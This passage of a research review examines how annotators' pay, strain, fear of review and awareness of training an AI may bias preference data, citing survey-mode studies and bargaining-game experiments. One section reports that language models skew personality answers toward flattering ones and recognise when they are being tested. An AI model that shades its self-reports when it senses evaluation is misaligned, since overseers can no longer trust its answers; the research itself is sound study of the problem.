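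Google wanted people with particular degrees, but a former manager said nobody checked whether the contributors had them. The manager also recalled Scale assigning 800 spammers to one team. Many were paid anyway because there were too few people to catch them, and some whom Scale removed came back by disguising their location. Scale's responses included blocking all contributors from some countries and advising supervisors to use a tool that supposedly detects ChatGPT's writing.

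A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the documents are good evidence that a lot of spam came in but don't show how much reached Google, let alone whether it changed a model.

### Experts' pride, fear and pay

Experts work under many of these conditions, but their profession also matters to them. Some join out of curiosity or to improve the software, as Fast Company Middle East reported, and many already work full-time in their fields. A lawyer who takes pride in careful work may check a citation that a faster annotator would let pass. But pride could also lead the lawyer to prefer a heavily qualified memo that colleagues would admire over a plainer one that a client could understand.

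Many people in this work suspect that they are training their replacements. Of the workers AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed, 36% believed this about their own jobs and 52% about other people's. Most respondents earned far less than Mercor's experts, but the experts make similar remarks. Mimi, a screenwriter, told Dzieza that an Emmy-winning documentary director had compared the work to digging one's own grave.

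Someone who believes this might hold back effort or mark good answers down, but that would do little to protect their job, because thousands of others are training the same models and one person's omissions would usually make almost no difference. An expert who earns $100 an hour for 20 hours a week would also risk losing $2,000 a week. Rubrics may be an exception, because an expert can leave out something that only experienced people know, and a reviewer would struggle to notice. People may also hold back out of resentment, without expecting it to protect their job.

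Pay could make experts more eager to please, depending on what else they could earn. A doctor with a full-time job can turn down the next project. Mercor was Chris's only source of income, and he did unpaid overtime to keep it. I expect people in his position to try hardest to work out what reviewers want, even if their hourly rate is lower than the doctor's.

No published study appears to have tested whether experts withhold effort or bias their judgments for any of these reasons. The interviews contain more examples of people working extra hours than of people holding back, although someone sabotaging a project might not tell a journalist. Researchers could test this directly by telling some experts, chosen at random, that their judgments will train a tool to assist their profession, telling the others that the tool will replace it, and comparing the two groups' work on the same tasks.

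### The rater state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain could change what annotators reward, even if the annotators don't want to please or mislead anyone. They define "rater state" as an annotator's current emotions, attention and self-control. If working conditions change that state for long enough, labels may reflect both the state and the quality of the answers, and annotators who work under the same conditions may shift together.

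They suggest two ways this could happen. Annotators might become distressed while labelling violent or abusive material for a safety project, then carry that distress into a project where they compare answers. Or the comparisons themselves might involve prompts about abuse, self-harm or grief.

They predict that annotators under sustained strain will prefer answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally, and delay any advice. If a user wrote that their father had just died, such an annotator would favour an answer that focuses on the grief over one that offers condolences and then turns to the funeral arrangements. The prediction draws on research suggesting that people use their own mood as evidence about whatever they are judging, and on attachment theory, which holds that distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

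Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five specific predictions:

1. The more disturbing content annotators have seen, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
2. Affected models show this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
3. Models trained with different workforces, under different conditions, differ most on prompts related to trauma.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models offer much more validation relative to advice.
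5. When a user mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support and less likely to give a stock refusal.

They contrast this with a developer that simply trains a model to be warm, which they assume would raise warmth by a similar amount on every kind of prompt. That assumption is doubtful, since a developer might deliberately make a model warmer towards people who are grieving.

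Shared conditions make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If annotators work in groups of n and the correlation between judgments within a group is ρ, the effective number of independent judgments is the total divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators who each give one label provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. This doesn't change the average size of a bias, but it makes the bias harder to estimate. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators.

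The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral factual matters, and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Researchers would collect at least five answers to each prompt, count features such as validating phrases, record how early they appear, and compare some answers with human replies from support forums. A first trial would use three successive versions of the publicly available model Tülu 3 8B, from before and after preference training.

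The trial could show whether the measurements work, but not whether strain caused anything. GPT-4o provided the preference ratings for Tülu's newly generated comparisons, so the trial might at most show that a style transferred from one model to another. Four of the five predictions also concern models' answers, which depend on many things besides the annotators. Only the prediction about disturbing content directly concerns annotators' preferences, and testing it on existing data would require records that vendors keep private.

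The hypothesis is untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that no public evidence shows it carrying over into preference ranking. The contractors in recent reporting mostly describe deadlines and money worries, which may affect people differently from months of viewing violent material. Exhausted annotators might just as plausibly lose patience with long, sympathetic answers and choose brisk ones.

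Timestamped labels would test the hypothesis better than models' answers would. The hypothesis becomes more plausible if annotators' choices drift during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts while the topics, models and instructions stay the same, and less plausible if the choices stay stable. Researchers could also put some annotators under mild stress and compare their choices with those of other annotators, although that would need ethical review.

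### From working conditions to labels

Surveys and reporting show that many annotators face tight time limits, insecure work and secrecy, but not how common these conditions are across the industry. Evidence that the conditions change annotators' behaviour comes mostly from individual accounts. The clearest are from Chris and the retail expert, who were writing material for models rather than choosing between answers. No public study has measured how any of these conditions affects preference labels. Claims that hurried annotators favour confident answers, that those in insecure work copy their reviewers' taste, and that distressed ones favour comforting answers are inferences from incentives or from psychological research on other tasks.

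Vendors could check the first of these with data they probably already have. When a vendor shortens the time limit partway through a project, it can give annotators some of the same pairs before and after the change. If these annotators then choose the longer or more confident answer more often, while annotators whose limit stayed the same do not, the shorter limit is the likely cause.

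## Workers who know the requester is watching: an experiment on looking good

Annotators may also change an answer because someone will see it, even if neither their pay nor their next contract depends on it. Survey researchers have found over decades of study that people tend to report more approved behaviour, and less disapproved behaviour, to an interviewer than in private.

### What people tell an interviewer

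In *From Telephone to the Web* (2015), Pew Research Center randomly assigned 3,003 Americans to answer the same 60 questions either on the phone with an interviewer or alone on the web. On the phone, 62% said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% on the web. Phone respondents were also more likely to say that gays and lesbians face a lot of discrimination (62% against 48%). They were less harsh about politicians. Among Republicans, 36% on the phone had a very unfavourable opinion of Hillary Clinton, compared with 53% on the web.

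Most of the differences were smaller, with a median of five percentage points. Some questions that seem to invite a flattering answer, such as whether people had volunteered in the past year, showed no significant difference. People on the phone also have to remember the options and may feel hurried, but Pew found little evidence that this affected the results.

The approved answer can also depend on who is answering. On the phone, 50% of white respondents said that black people face a lot of discrimination, compared with 37% on the web. Among black respondents, 71% said so on the phone, compared with 86% on the web. Opposite shifts like these partly cancel out in a pooled average.

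### How researchers detect the effect

Comparing a private survey with an interview shows that answers change, but researchers need records to tell which answers are true. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* compared university graduates' answers with the university's data. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, report that graduates most often denied poor academic performance when a live interviewer asked, but that many also denied it to an automated phone system or on the web.

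A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. Each person in one group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of that person. People in another group see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the groups average 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of people in the second group counted the sensitive statement.

Randomised response hides answers in a different way. For example, people flip a coin, and some must say "yes" whatever the truth is, depending on the result, so a "yes" from any one person proves nothing. Höglinger and Jann tried three versions with 6,505 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers could cheat in a dice game to win $2 and were then asked whether they had cheated. Two versions did no better than asking directly. The third got more cheats to admit it but also wrongly identified more honest people as cheats.

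Other researchers use the Marlowe-Crowne scale to measure how much a person wants approval. People say whether statements such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" are true of them, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) explains. Few people could honestly agree with many such statements, so a high score suggests that someone is trying to look good.

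People can also hold a flattering view of themselves without knowing it. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode to health services* cites evidence that deliberate impression management changes with anonymity but self-deception does not. A private form would therefore remove only part of the effect.

### The experiment with AI advice

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people would do a labelling task worse to avoid making a bad impression that would do them no harm. In the experiment, 220 US workers on Prolific sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". After choosing a category, they saw an AI model's suggestion. If it differed from their answer, they could switch to it or keep their own. Almog truthfully told them in the instructions that the model was right 85% of the time.

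Everyone earned $7, plus another $5 if their final answer about one randomly chosen photograph was right. They also had to join a video call of a minute or two, in which Almog told them whether they had won the bonus. Half knew in advance that Almog would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. Both groups expected a call, so the difference between them comes from the review.

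Workers who expected no review switched 79% of the time when the AI disagreed with them. Those who expected a review switched 6.9 percentage points less often. Across all 50 rounds, including those where the AI agreed, use of the advice fell by 4.5 points from 44%. Final accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%.

The two groups' first answers were about equally accurate and took about the same time, so the reviewed group seems to have lost accuracy by rejecting good advice. Almog estimates that when these workers kept their own answer over the AI's, they were right only about 25% of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on the AI being right 85% of the time in these cases too, and the AI was probably less reliable on photographs where a person disagreed with it.

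With 110 people in each group, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 2 to 12 points for the fall in switching and from about 0.5 to 5 points for the loss of accuracy. The sacrifice was also small, about 14 cents (2.7% of a $5 bonus). The experiment shows that people will give up a little money to make a better impression, but they might not give up much more.

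Before the call, 42 people in the reviewed group said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 in the other group. This supports embarrassment as the explanation, but workers may have taken the review as a hint that the researcher disapproved of relying on AI. Almog kept the wording neutral and regards deference to an authority figure as part of what the experiment was meant to capture. The distinction matters to requesters because clearer instructions could correct a wrong guess about what they want but wouldn't make a review less embarrassing.

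In an exploratory analysis, the fall in AI use came from non-white workers, who made up about 38% of the sample, while white workers showed no response. Almog also looked for differences by gender and age and found none. The result comes from so few people that it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which 450 annotators hired through Upwork did the same task. A human resources specialist scored them, and higher scores improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. When the specialist could see how often they had taken the AI's advice, they took it in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. In another group, workers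 also knew that the specialist had heard about their good track records, and this made no difference.

Their worry was partly justified. When rehired workers scored one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though they could earn money from a partner's correct answers. The Prolific experiment is better evidence for self-presentation alone, because the Upwork experiment did not separate the wish to look good from the wish to be rehired.

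### What might carry over to preference labels

Almog could measure the loss in accuracy because each photograph had a right answer. A comparison between two chatbot answers usually doesn't, so a choice made to impress a reviewer would look like any other preference. Almog's workers also earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to resist the urge to look independent. An annotator comparing two answers about abortion may have no such reason, so the effect could be larger, but it could also be smaller because few annotators expect a video call about their choices. The 2.7-point loss is therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect on preference data.

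People comparing replies probably also want to make a different impression than the Upwork workers did. Almog let those workers choose a compliment for their public feedback. More than twice as many chose the one about confidence in their own judgment when they expected the feedback to mention their use of AI. Someone comparing two replies to a racist joke is more likely to worry about seeming prejudiced.

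Which choice looks respectable depends on who the annotator imagines is reading. A crowdworker who never hears from the requester may picture nobody, while a contractor may know the reviewer by name. Annotators who picture a safety team may see a refusal as the respectable choice, while those who picture a customer may favor the more helpful answer. Some may think mainly about the AI that will learn from their choices, an influence tested by the bargaining-game experiments in the next section.

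*The interdependence of determinants for the strength and direction of social desirability* (2007), a study of surveys about racial attitudes, proposes that social desirability bias occurs only when people want approval, lack privacy, and have a clear idea of which answer others approve of. Contractors whose work goes to a reviewer often meet the first two conditions.

The third is less certain. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, five people independently picked the answer to each survey question that they thought was most socially approved. On three questions, including ones about climate change and immigration, all five agreed on the direction of the approved answer, but two chose a more moderate option. Annotators who differ only in degree would still shift their labels in the same direction when they try to look good. If they also disagree about the direction,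 the shifts will partly cancel out.

The effect should be strongest when most people would recognise the respectable answer, for instance when one of two replies contains a slur. It may also affect choices on questions about sex. If a user asks whether an unusual sexual practice is safe, a frank answer may be more useful, but an annotator who expects a reviewer to see the choice may prefer one that just recommends talking to a doctor. The cautious answer is usually easier to defend on questions about harm.

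Annotators might favour mild answers to political questions. When Pew asked people to rate Democratic leaders in Congress from 0 to 100, 45% of phone respondents chose a number near the middle, compared with 36% on the web. There is little reason to expect such effects when annotators are comparing two recipes.

Some requesters also ask annotators to explain their choices in writing. This could strengthen the effect, because an explanation gives a reviewer more to judge and some honest reasons are awkward to write down ("the rude one was funnier"). Having to explain could also make people read more carefully. No published study appears to have tested whether explanations make annotators choose more respectable answers. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowdworkers checked claims about COVID-19, and those who explained their ratings in their own words tended to be more accurate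 than those who only copied text from a web page, though this may be because careful people are more willing to write.

### How little direct evidence there is

No published experiment appears to have changed who would see people's toxicity, harm or preference labels while keeping the task the same. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* applied ideas from survey research to hate-speech labelling, but examined the structure and order of the task.

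The closest evidence comes from Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023). In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, they had 109 Mechanical Turk workers label tweets for hate speech against women and interviewed nine others about how they did such work. One interviewee followed the requester's definition of hate speech even when they disagreed with it. Another avoided subjective judgments because some requesters refuse to pay for them. A third, with years of experience on the platform, felt secure enough to use their own judgment and preferred to err on the side of caution if a tweet might make somebody uncomfortable.

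Most of these reasons concern money or personal values. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, similarly concludes that the threat of non-payment makes workers suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants. Workers would respond to that incentive even if they did not care what the requester thought of them.

The labels suggest that workers' own views often still affect their answers. In the study by Hettiachchi and colleagues, right-leaning workers marked 42% of tweets as hate speech in the first round, against 29% for left-leaning workers, and agreement among workers was only slightly better than chance. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. If everyone had given the same respectable answer, these differences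 would have disappeared. Annotators in both studies could still have shared a smaller shift toward that answer, which neither study was designed to detect.

Showing annotators the same pair twice wouldn't reveal such a shift, because someone who picks the respectable answer to please a reviewer will probably pick it again.

An adaptation of Almog's design could test the effect. Researchers would tell half the annotators that a team member will go through their choices with them, and the other half that nobody will see individual choices. Everyone would get the same pay and the same pairs, some about sex, politics or prejudice and some about neutral subjects. Researchers would need about 1,600 independent labels from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% on the sensitive pairs, and more if each person labels many pairs. A shift of that size would matter because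 a reward model fitted to the reviewed group's labels would score the respectable answer about 0.2 higher than the other, even though unobserved annotators had no preference between the two.

A list experiment could also work. Annotators would see four or five pairs and report only how many times they preferred the first answer. Only half of the annotators would see the sensitive pair. This protects their privacy but discards most of the information needed to train a reward model, so it would be more useful for checking a dataset than for collecting one.

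### Language models' flattering answers about themselves

Language models also give socially desirable answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). The models' scores were skewed towards the desirable end of each trait, more so in larger and newer models. GPT-4's answers became more flattering when a prompt contained more questions. Rewording the questions made little difference, so the models probably weren't just repeating memorised answers.

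The models may have been responding to signs that they were taking a test. After seeing five random questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the prompt said outright that this was a personality survey, the answers were skewed even with a single question.

According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models avoid reporting less socially approved values, such as hedonism, when asked directly, but express them when prompted indirectly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) has models choose between two statements in each of 30 pairs. The statements in a pair describe different traits but are about equally flattering, so a model can't make itself look better by picking one.

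*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested models as annotators and found that some applied the hate-speech label too rarely and others too often. It interprets both errors as socially desirable responding, since one model may be avoiding a harsh label and another may be trying not to appear tolerant of hate speech. This explanation is hard to disprove because it fits errors in either direction.

None of this shows that annotators' wish to look good caused the models' answers. Models learn from a great deal of text in which people describe themselves favourably, and they could pick up the habit before any preference training. Developers also train assistants to be friendly and even-tempered, which tends to raise their agreeableness scores and lower their neuroticism scores.

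Preference labels could produce the same result even if every annotator were honest. Most people would rather deal with a cheerful assistant than an anxious one, so an annotator who didn't care about approval would still tend to pick the cheerful reply. Comparing a model before and after preference training would show whether the training made its answers more flattering, but not why. To isolate the effect of annotators' wish to look good, researchers could train two copies of a model on labels that differ only in whether the annotators expected someone to review their choices, then give both copies the same questionnaire.

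## People who know they are training an AI: the bargaining-game experiments

Annotators may also change their choices because an AI will learn from them, even if no person ever sees those choices. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, of Washington University in St. Louis, have tested this with a game about dividing money. The game is very different from judging chatbot answers, but each choice has a monetary cost, so researchers can measure how much people will give up to influence an AI.

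In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum such as $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. The players get their proposed shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. Someone who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the sum. One prominent explanation is that a low offer makes them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

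### Turning down money to teach an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people on Prolific play 24 rounds as the responder. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other people. Before they started, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them in every round. The other 103 played the same game but were told nothing about training.

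The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $1 to $3, than the other participants did. Both groups accepted offers of $4 to $6 about equally often. Going by the reported test statistics, the difference on unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect.

Rejecting offers cost the participants little. Their bonus was 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so accepting a $2 offer was worth ten cents, and only if that round was chosen. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up about five cents on average. The follow-up session paid 15%, so an AI that offered $5 there instead of $2 would be worth another 45 cents. Participants may have been giving up a little money now to earn more later. Kool didn't find that surprising and told TRIADS,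 the university institute that funded the work, that people often accept a small cost now for a larger gain later.

The second experiment removed this motive for some participants. Of 335 people, 127 trained an AI that they expected to meet, 107 trained one that only other people would meet, and 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the people who heard nothing about training. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations for those who expected to meet the AI and about 0.7 for those who did not, and the two training groups did not differ detectably. TRIADS also reports similar results from a version in which nobody in the study would meet the AI.

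The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. People who expected to meet the AI shifted by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and by about 0.6 in the second, although the conditions were almost identical. Because the samples were small, each figure could be off by nearly 0.3 either way. In the second experiment, the training groups also accepted fewer $4 offers, which had not happened in the first.

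Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it. Suppose people accept $3 offers 80% of the time and always accept $5 offers. An AI that tries to earn as much as possible would then offer $3, because keeping $7 in 80% of rounds averages $5.60, compared with $5 from an even split. If people training the AI accept $3 only 65% of the time, the low offer averages $4.55, and the AI would earn more by splitting evenly. An AI that copied the participants' own play would instead learn from the same rejections to turn down low offers. The researchers expect that people would reject low offers even more often if they knew that the AI was trying to maximise its own reward.

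### The change lasted for days

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, PNAS, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Across the experiments, people changed their play to train the AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit from doing so.

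The webcam icon was a weakness of the 2023 design because it might have made people feel watched. They might then have given up money to look good, like the workers who rejected AI advice before a video call. The researchers therefore removed the icon, and people training the AI still gave up money, as Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports. This makes wanting to look good a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since participants still knew that researchers were recording their choices for a purpose.

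Participants came back two or three days later and played again. This time the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way, even though that session had lasted only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

Other explanations also fit. Participants may have wanted to stay consistent after deciding that a $3 offer was insulting, or they may have changed their minds after thinking seriously about fair offers for the first time. Some may not have believed the new instructions. A wish to teach the AI cannot directly explain choices people made once they knew the teaching had stopped.

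If annotators behave similarly, they could carry a standard from one project to the next. A contractor who has spent a month choosing cautious answers for a safety project might keep favoring caution when comparing short stories. It would also be hard to find out what experienced annotators prefer as ordinary readers, because asking them to choose "just for yourself" might not undo the habit.

### Intuition or deliberation

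In the first of these experiments, rejecting a low offer was fair and could also benefit the participant later. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated fairness from personal benefit by having participants train an AI to respond to offers that either they or other participants would make in a follow-up session.

Participants who would later make the proposals had good reason to accept every offer. Rejecting a $2 offer forfeits the $2 and helps teach the AI to reject such offers later, when the participant will be proposing to keep $8. Across three experiments, the people training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that these participants relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

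The result is good evidence against a purely selfish motive, but weaker evidence about how people were thinking, because someone can carefully decide that a fair AI is worth the money. In the PNAS experiments, the team had not asked people about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all and "could just be taking the easy way out".

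The distinction would matter to a requester because telling annotators to slow down might weaken an impulse but strengthen a considered wish to set the model an example.

### Consent forms and the people who read them

Privacy rules increasingly require organisations to tell people when their data will train AI and to get their consent. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) asked whether disclosure and consent change the data. The people who consent may differ from those who refuse. People may also change their behaviour once they know about the training, or only after reading the details.

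In their first experiment, the researchers varied whether participants could opt in to AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most didn't read the information. Those who opted in without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A second experiment compared brief and detailed notices. People spent about the same time reading each kind, and their behaviour changed by similar amounts.

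Treiman and colleagues conclude that a notice changes the data only when people engage with it. But people chose whether to read the notice, and those who read about future participants may already have cared more about treating them fairly. Comparing readers with non-readers can't separate the effect of the information from this difference. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers assigned people to groups at random and repeated the message in every round, so participants could hardly miss it. The average shift in those experiments suggests that the information has an effect of its own, though perhaps smaller than the gap between readers and non-readers.

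This result matters most for data from ordinary chatbot users, who may click thumbs-up without ever opening the terms of use. The pooled data would then mix judgments from people who know they are training an AI with judgments from people who don't. The developer could separate the two by recording who opened the terms, but not from the clicks alone. Shortening the terms might not help, judging by the second experiment.

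Disclosure may also affect who contributes data. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes work by Staub, Peukert and colleagues on whether people become less willing to share photos, music and writing online when AI companies train on them. Most players in the bargaining game opted in, so that experiment had little room for this kind of selection, but a service where half the users refused would have much more.

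### Dictators who trained an algorithm

An experiment in Germany seems at first to contradict the St. Louis results. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used the dictator game, in which one player decides the split and the other, the receiver, has no say. The players were students from Goethe University Frankfurt, who took part online in the summer of 2020, and 161 of them were dictators.

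Each dictator made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money that both players had earned through tedious tasks. One option, the selfish one, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other option did. An algorithm then learned from the 30 choices, predicted what that dictator would choose in a 31st game, and put the prediction into effect. The players' pay depended on this 31st result and on one of the dictator's own choices, picked at random. Every dictator knew all this from the start.

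The conditions differed in whom else the algorithm would affect and whether the dictator could end up with the receiver's share. The last column of the table covers only games in which one option was better for the dictator and the other for the receiver.

| What the algorithm's decision affected | Dictators | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices, conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|
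| The dictator's own pair | 34 | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| The same, plus a future pair of strangers | 34 | 71.1% | 68.3% |
| The same, and the dictator also gets half of what the future dictator gets | 30 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of getting half of the future receiver's share instead | 31 | 58.7% | 48.4% |
| The dictator's own pair only, with a 50% chance that the two players swap shares | 32 | 63.9% | 58.2% |

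Dictators who knew that their choices would also affect strangers were no more generous than those whose choices affected only their own pair. When a dictator might later receive the future receiver's share, selfish choices in the games with conflicting interests fell from 73.0% to 48.4%. This drop remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Self-interest explains only part of this behavior. Klockmann and colleagues calculated that dictators who faced this risk would have picked the selfish option in 80% of games if they had cared only about money, but they actually picked it in 58.7%. The researchers suggest that uncertainty about one's own position makes people think more broadly about what is fair, as in the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing rules for a society without knowing one's place in it.

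The evidence that people were thinking about the future pair is weaker. It comes from comparing the two groups that faced a possible swap. In the group with a future pair, 48.4% of choices were selfish, compared with 58.2% in the group without one. After the corrections, this difference was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The dictators who might receive the future receiver's share also took longer over each choice, an average of 13.9 seconds against 9.9 for those sure of the future dictator's share. The more generous group therefore decided more slowly, which fits poorly with the idea that people are fair to an AI mainly on impulse. But the researchers had not planned the timing analysis, and people may need longer simply because a swap is more complicated.

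### Why the results differ

Treiman, Ho and Kool compared people who were training an AI with people who weren't, but all of Klockmann's dictators were training an algorithm, including those whose choices affected only their own pair. If knowing they were training an algorithm made the dictators more generous, it could have done so equally in every group, and Klockmann's experiment would not have shown the effect.

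The closest match to the German experiment in the St. Louis work is the comparison between people who trained an AI for themselves and people who trained one only for others. These two groups behaved alike, just as the dictators in the German experiment did with and without a future pair of strangers.

Klockmann's groups were also small, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on generosity. In the games with conflicting interests, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding the future pair runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points in selfish choices to a rise of about 14.

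The players' positions may matter too. A responder who rejects $2 is teaching the AI to treat responders better, while a dictator who gives money away is teaching it to leave future dictators with less. People who mostly want the AI to be good to those in their own position would reject low offers as responders and, as dictators, keep the money unless they might become the receiver. This explains many of the results, but it doesn't easily explain the 2025 experiments, in which people trained an AI to reject low offers that they might later want to make themselves.

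The German team also told dictators exactly what the algorithm would do: predict their own next choice. Someone who expects a machine to copy them has a reason to choose as usual, so that it makes the choice they would have made. The St. Louis participants could imagine that they were setting an example. The German students also played for more money, earning €13.17 on average, while the St. Louis participants risked a few cents. Treiman and colleagues point out that responders accept more unfair offers when the stakes rise, so some of their effect might disappear if rejecting an unfair offer cost more.

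### From money to chatbot answers

Treiman, Ho and Kool say their 2023 findings apply only to situations that resemble the ultimatum game. Comparing two chatbot answers differs from playing the game in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

A responder in the game is deciding about their own money, with training as a side effect, whereas an annotator who picks the better of two answers is already saying how a model should behave. Most annotators know that they are training an AI, so there may be no natural group of unaware annotators to compare them with. The question for preference data is whether people choose differently when they think about the model's future users than when they think only about which answer they would like to read. The wording of requesters' instructions probably influences this (see the next section).

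People in the game gave up money, though not much, to teach the AI. Choosing a different chatbot answer usually costs an annotator nothing, so one who feels strongly about how models should behave has even less reason to hold back. But few comparisons provoke the kind of reaction that an insulting offer does. Someone choosing between two explanations of photosynthesis may only want the AI to get the facts right.

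The game also has an obvious standard of fairness, an even split, so people who want a fair AI all push it in the same direction. Treiman and colleagues contrast this with allocating donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give to age, urgency and waiting time. Judging text is often more like allocating kidneys. One annotator may want to teach a model to be gentle and another to be frank, so annotators are likely to push a model in the same direction only where most of them agree on what good behaviour is, for example that an AI shouldn't insult people.

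Another difference is how much one person's data matters. Each of Klockmann's dictators supplied all the training data for their own pair and half of it for the future pair. The researchers argue that if people don't adjust their choices for strangers even then, they are very unlikely to do so when their data is a small part of the total. An annotator who supplies one label in 100,000 might conclude that the label makes no difference. But people don't always reason this way. Many vote in national elections, and the shift in the St. Louis experiments persisted, which suggests that it doesn't depend on people carefully estimating their influence.

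I therefore think the games are good evidence that knowing they are training an AI can change what people choose, but very weak evidence about how much it changes preference labels. A shift of 0.36 or 0.7 standard deviations in rejected offers can't be converted into a percentage of labels changed.

### A distortion or a better report?

Treiman, Ho and Kool regard the shift as a problem because developers often assume that training data reflects how people normally behave, and these experiments show that it may not. In Government Technology, Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned to drive perfectly might be more dangerous, because it would stop when the driver behind expected it to keep going. If an AI has to predict what people do or fit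 in with them, a change in their behaviour during training introduces error.

People who know they are training an AI may change their choices to tell it how to behave, and those choices could then be more informative than their usual ones. A responder who would accept $2 from a stranger is showing what they will tolerate, which doesn't mean they think the offer is good or want an AI to make such offers to millions of people. If they reject $2 when an AI is learning from them, they are reporting their view of what the AI should do.

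Treiman, for example, told the same reporter that she sometimes swipes quickly past a video so that the algorithm will show her fewer like it. The swipe accurately reflects what she wants to see, even though it is a misleading record of what catches her attention. A feed that learned only from her unguarded viewing would show her more videos she doesn't want.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval worry instead that people are often selfish and that an algorithm trained to imitate them may reproduce unfairness. They would welcome more generous training choices and are disappointed that knowing they were training an AI didn't by itself make people more generous. They suggest giving machines explicit moral rules in addition to human data.

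The evidence doesn't settle whether participants were reporting a norm or acting out of habit. Those who gave up money to train an AI they would never meet, and those who responded only after reading what their data was for, seem to have been reporting a norm. But the change persisted after training ended, which looks more like habit, unless people had come to believe that low offers were unacceptable in general. Some people will instead try to teach an AI something harmful, as Twitter users did in 2016 when they got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. Others may exaggerate their views to move a model further (discussed in a later section).

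Researchers could make progress by measuring the norm separately. Participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) judged whether each possible choice by a human or a language model in an economic game was socially appropriate, meaning that most people would agree it was correct or ethical. These judgments could serve as a benchmark for the training experiments. If people who train an AI choose what they and others rate as appropriate, their choices probably reflect the norm accurately. If they reject offers that most people consider acceptable, they are applying a stricter standard than the norm.

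For preference data, the better interpretation depends on what the developer wants to learn. An annotator might laugh at a crude joke and still choose a milder one, because the model will also talk to teenagers. That label is a good measure of what the annotator thinks a model should say, but not of what they find funny. Another annotator might pick the crude joke because it made them laugh. The reward model receives both labels in the same form, with no record that the annotators were answering different questions.

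## What annotators are told their judgment is for: three data collections compared

A requester first has to decide why it is asking for other people's judgments. It could then tell annotators whether to judge what they enjoy or what a model should say, so that the two kinds of judgment aren't mixed.

### Three reasons to ask an annotator

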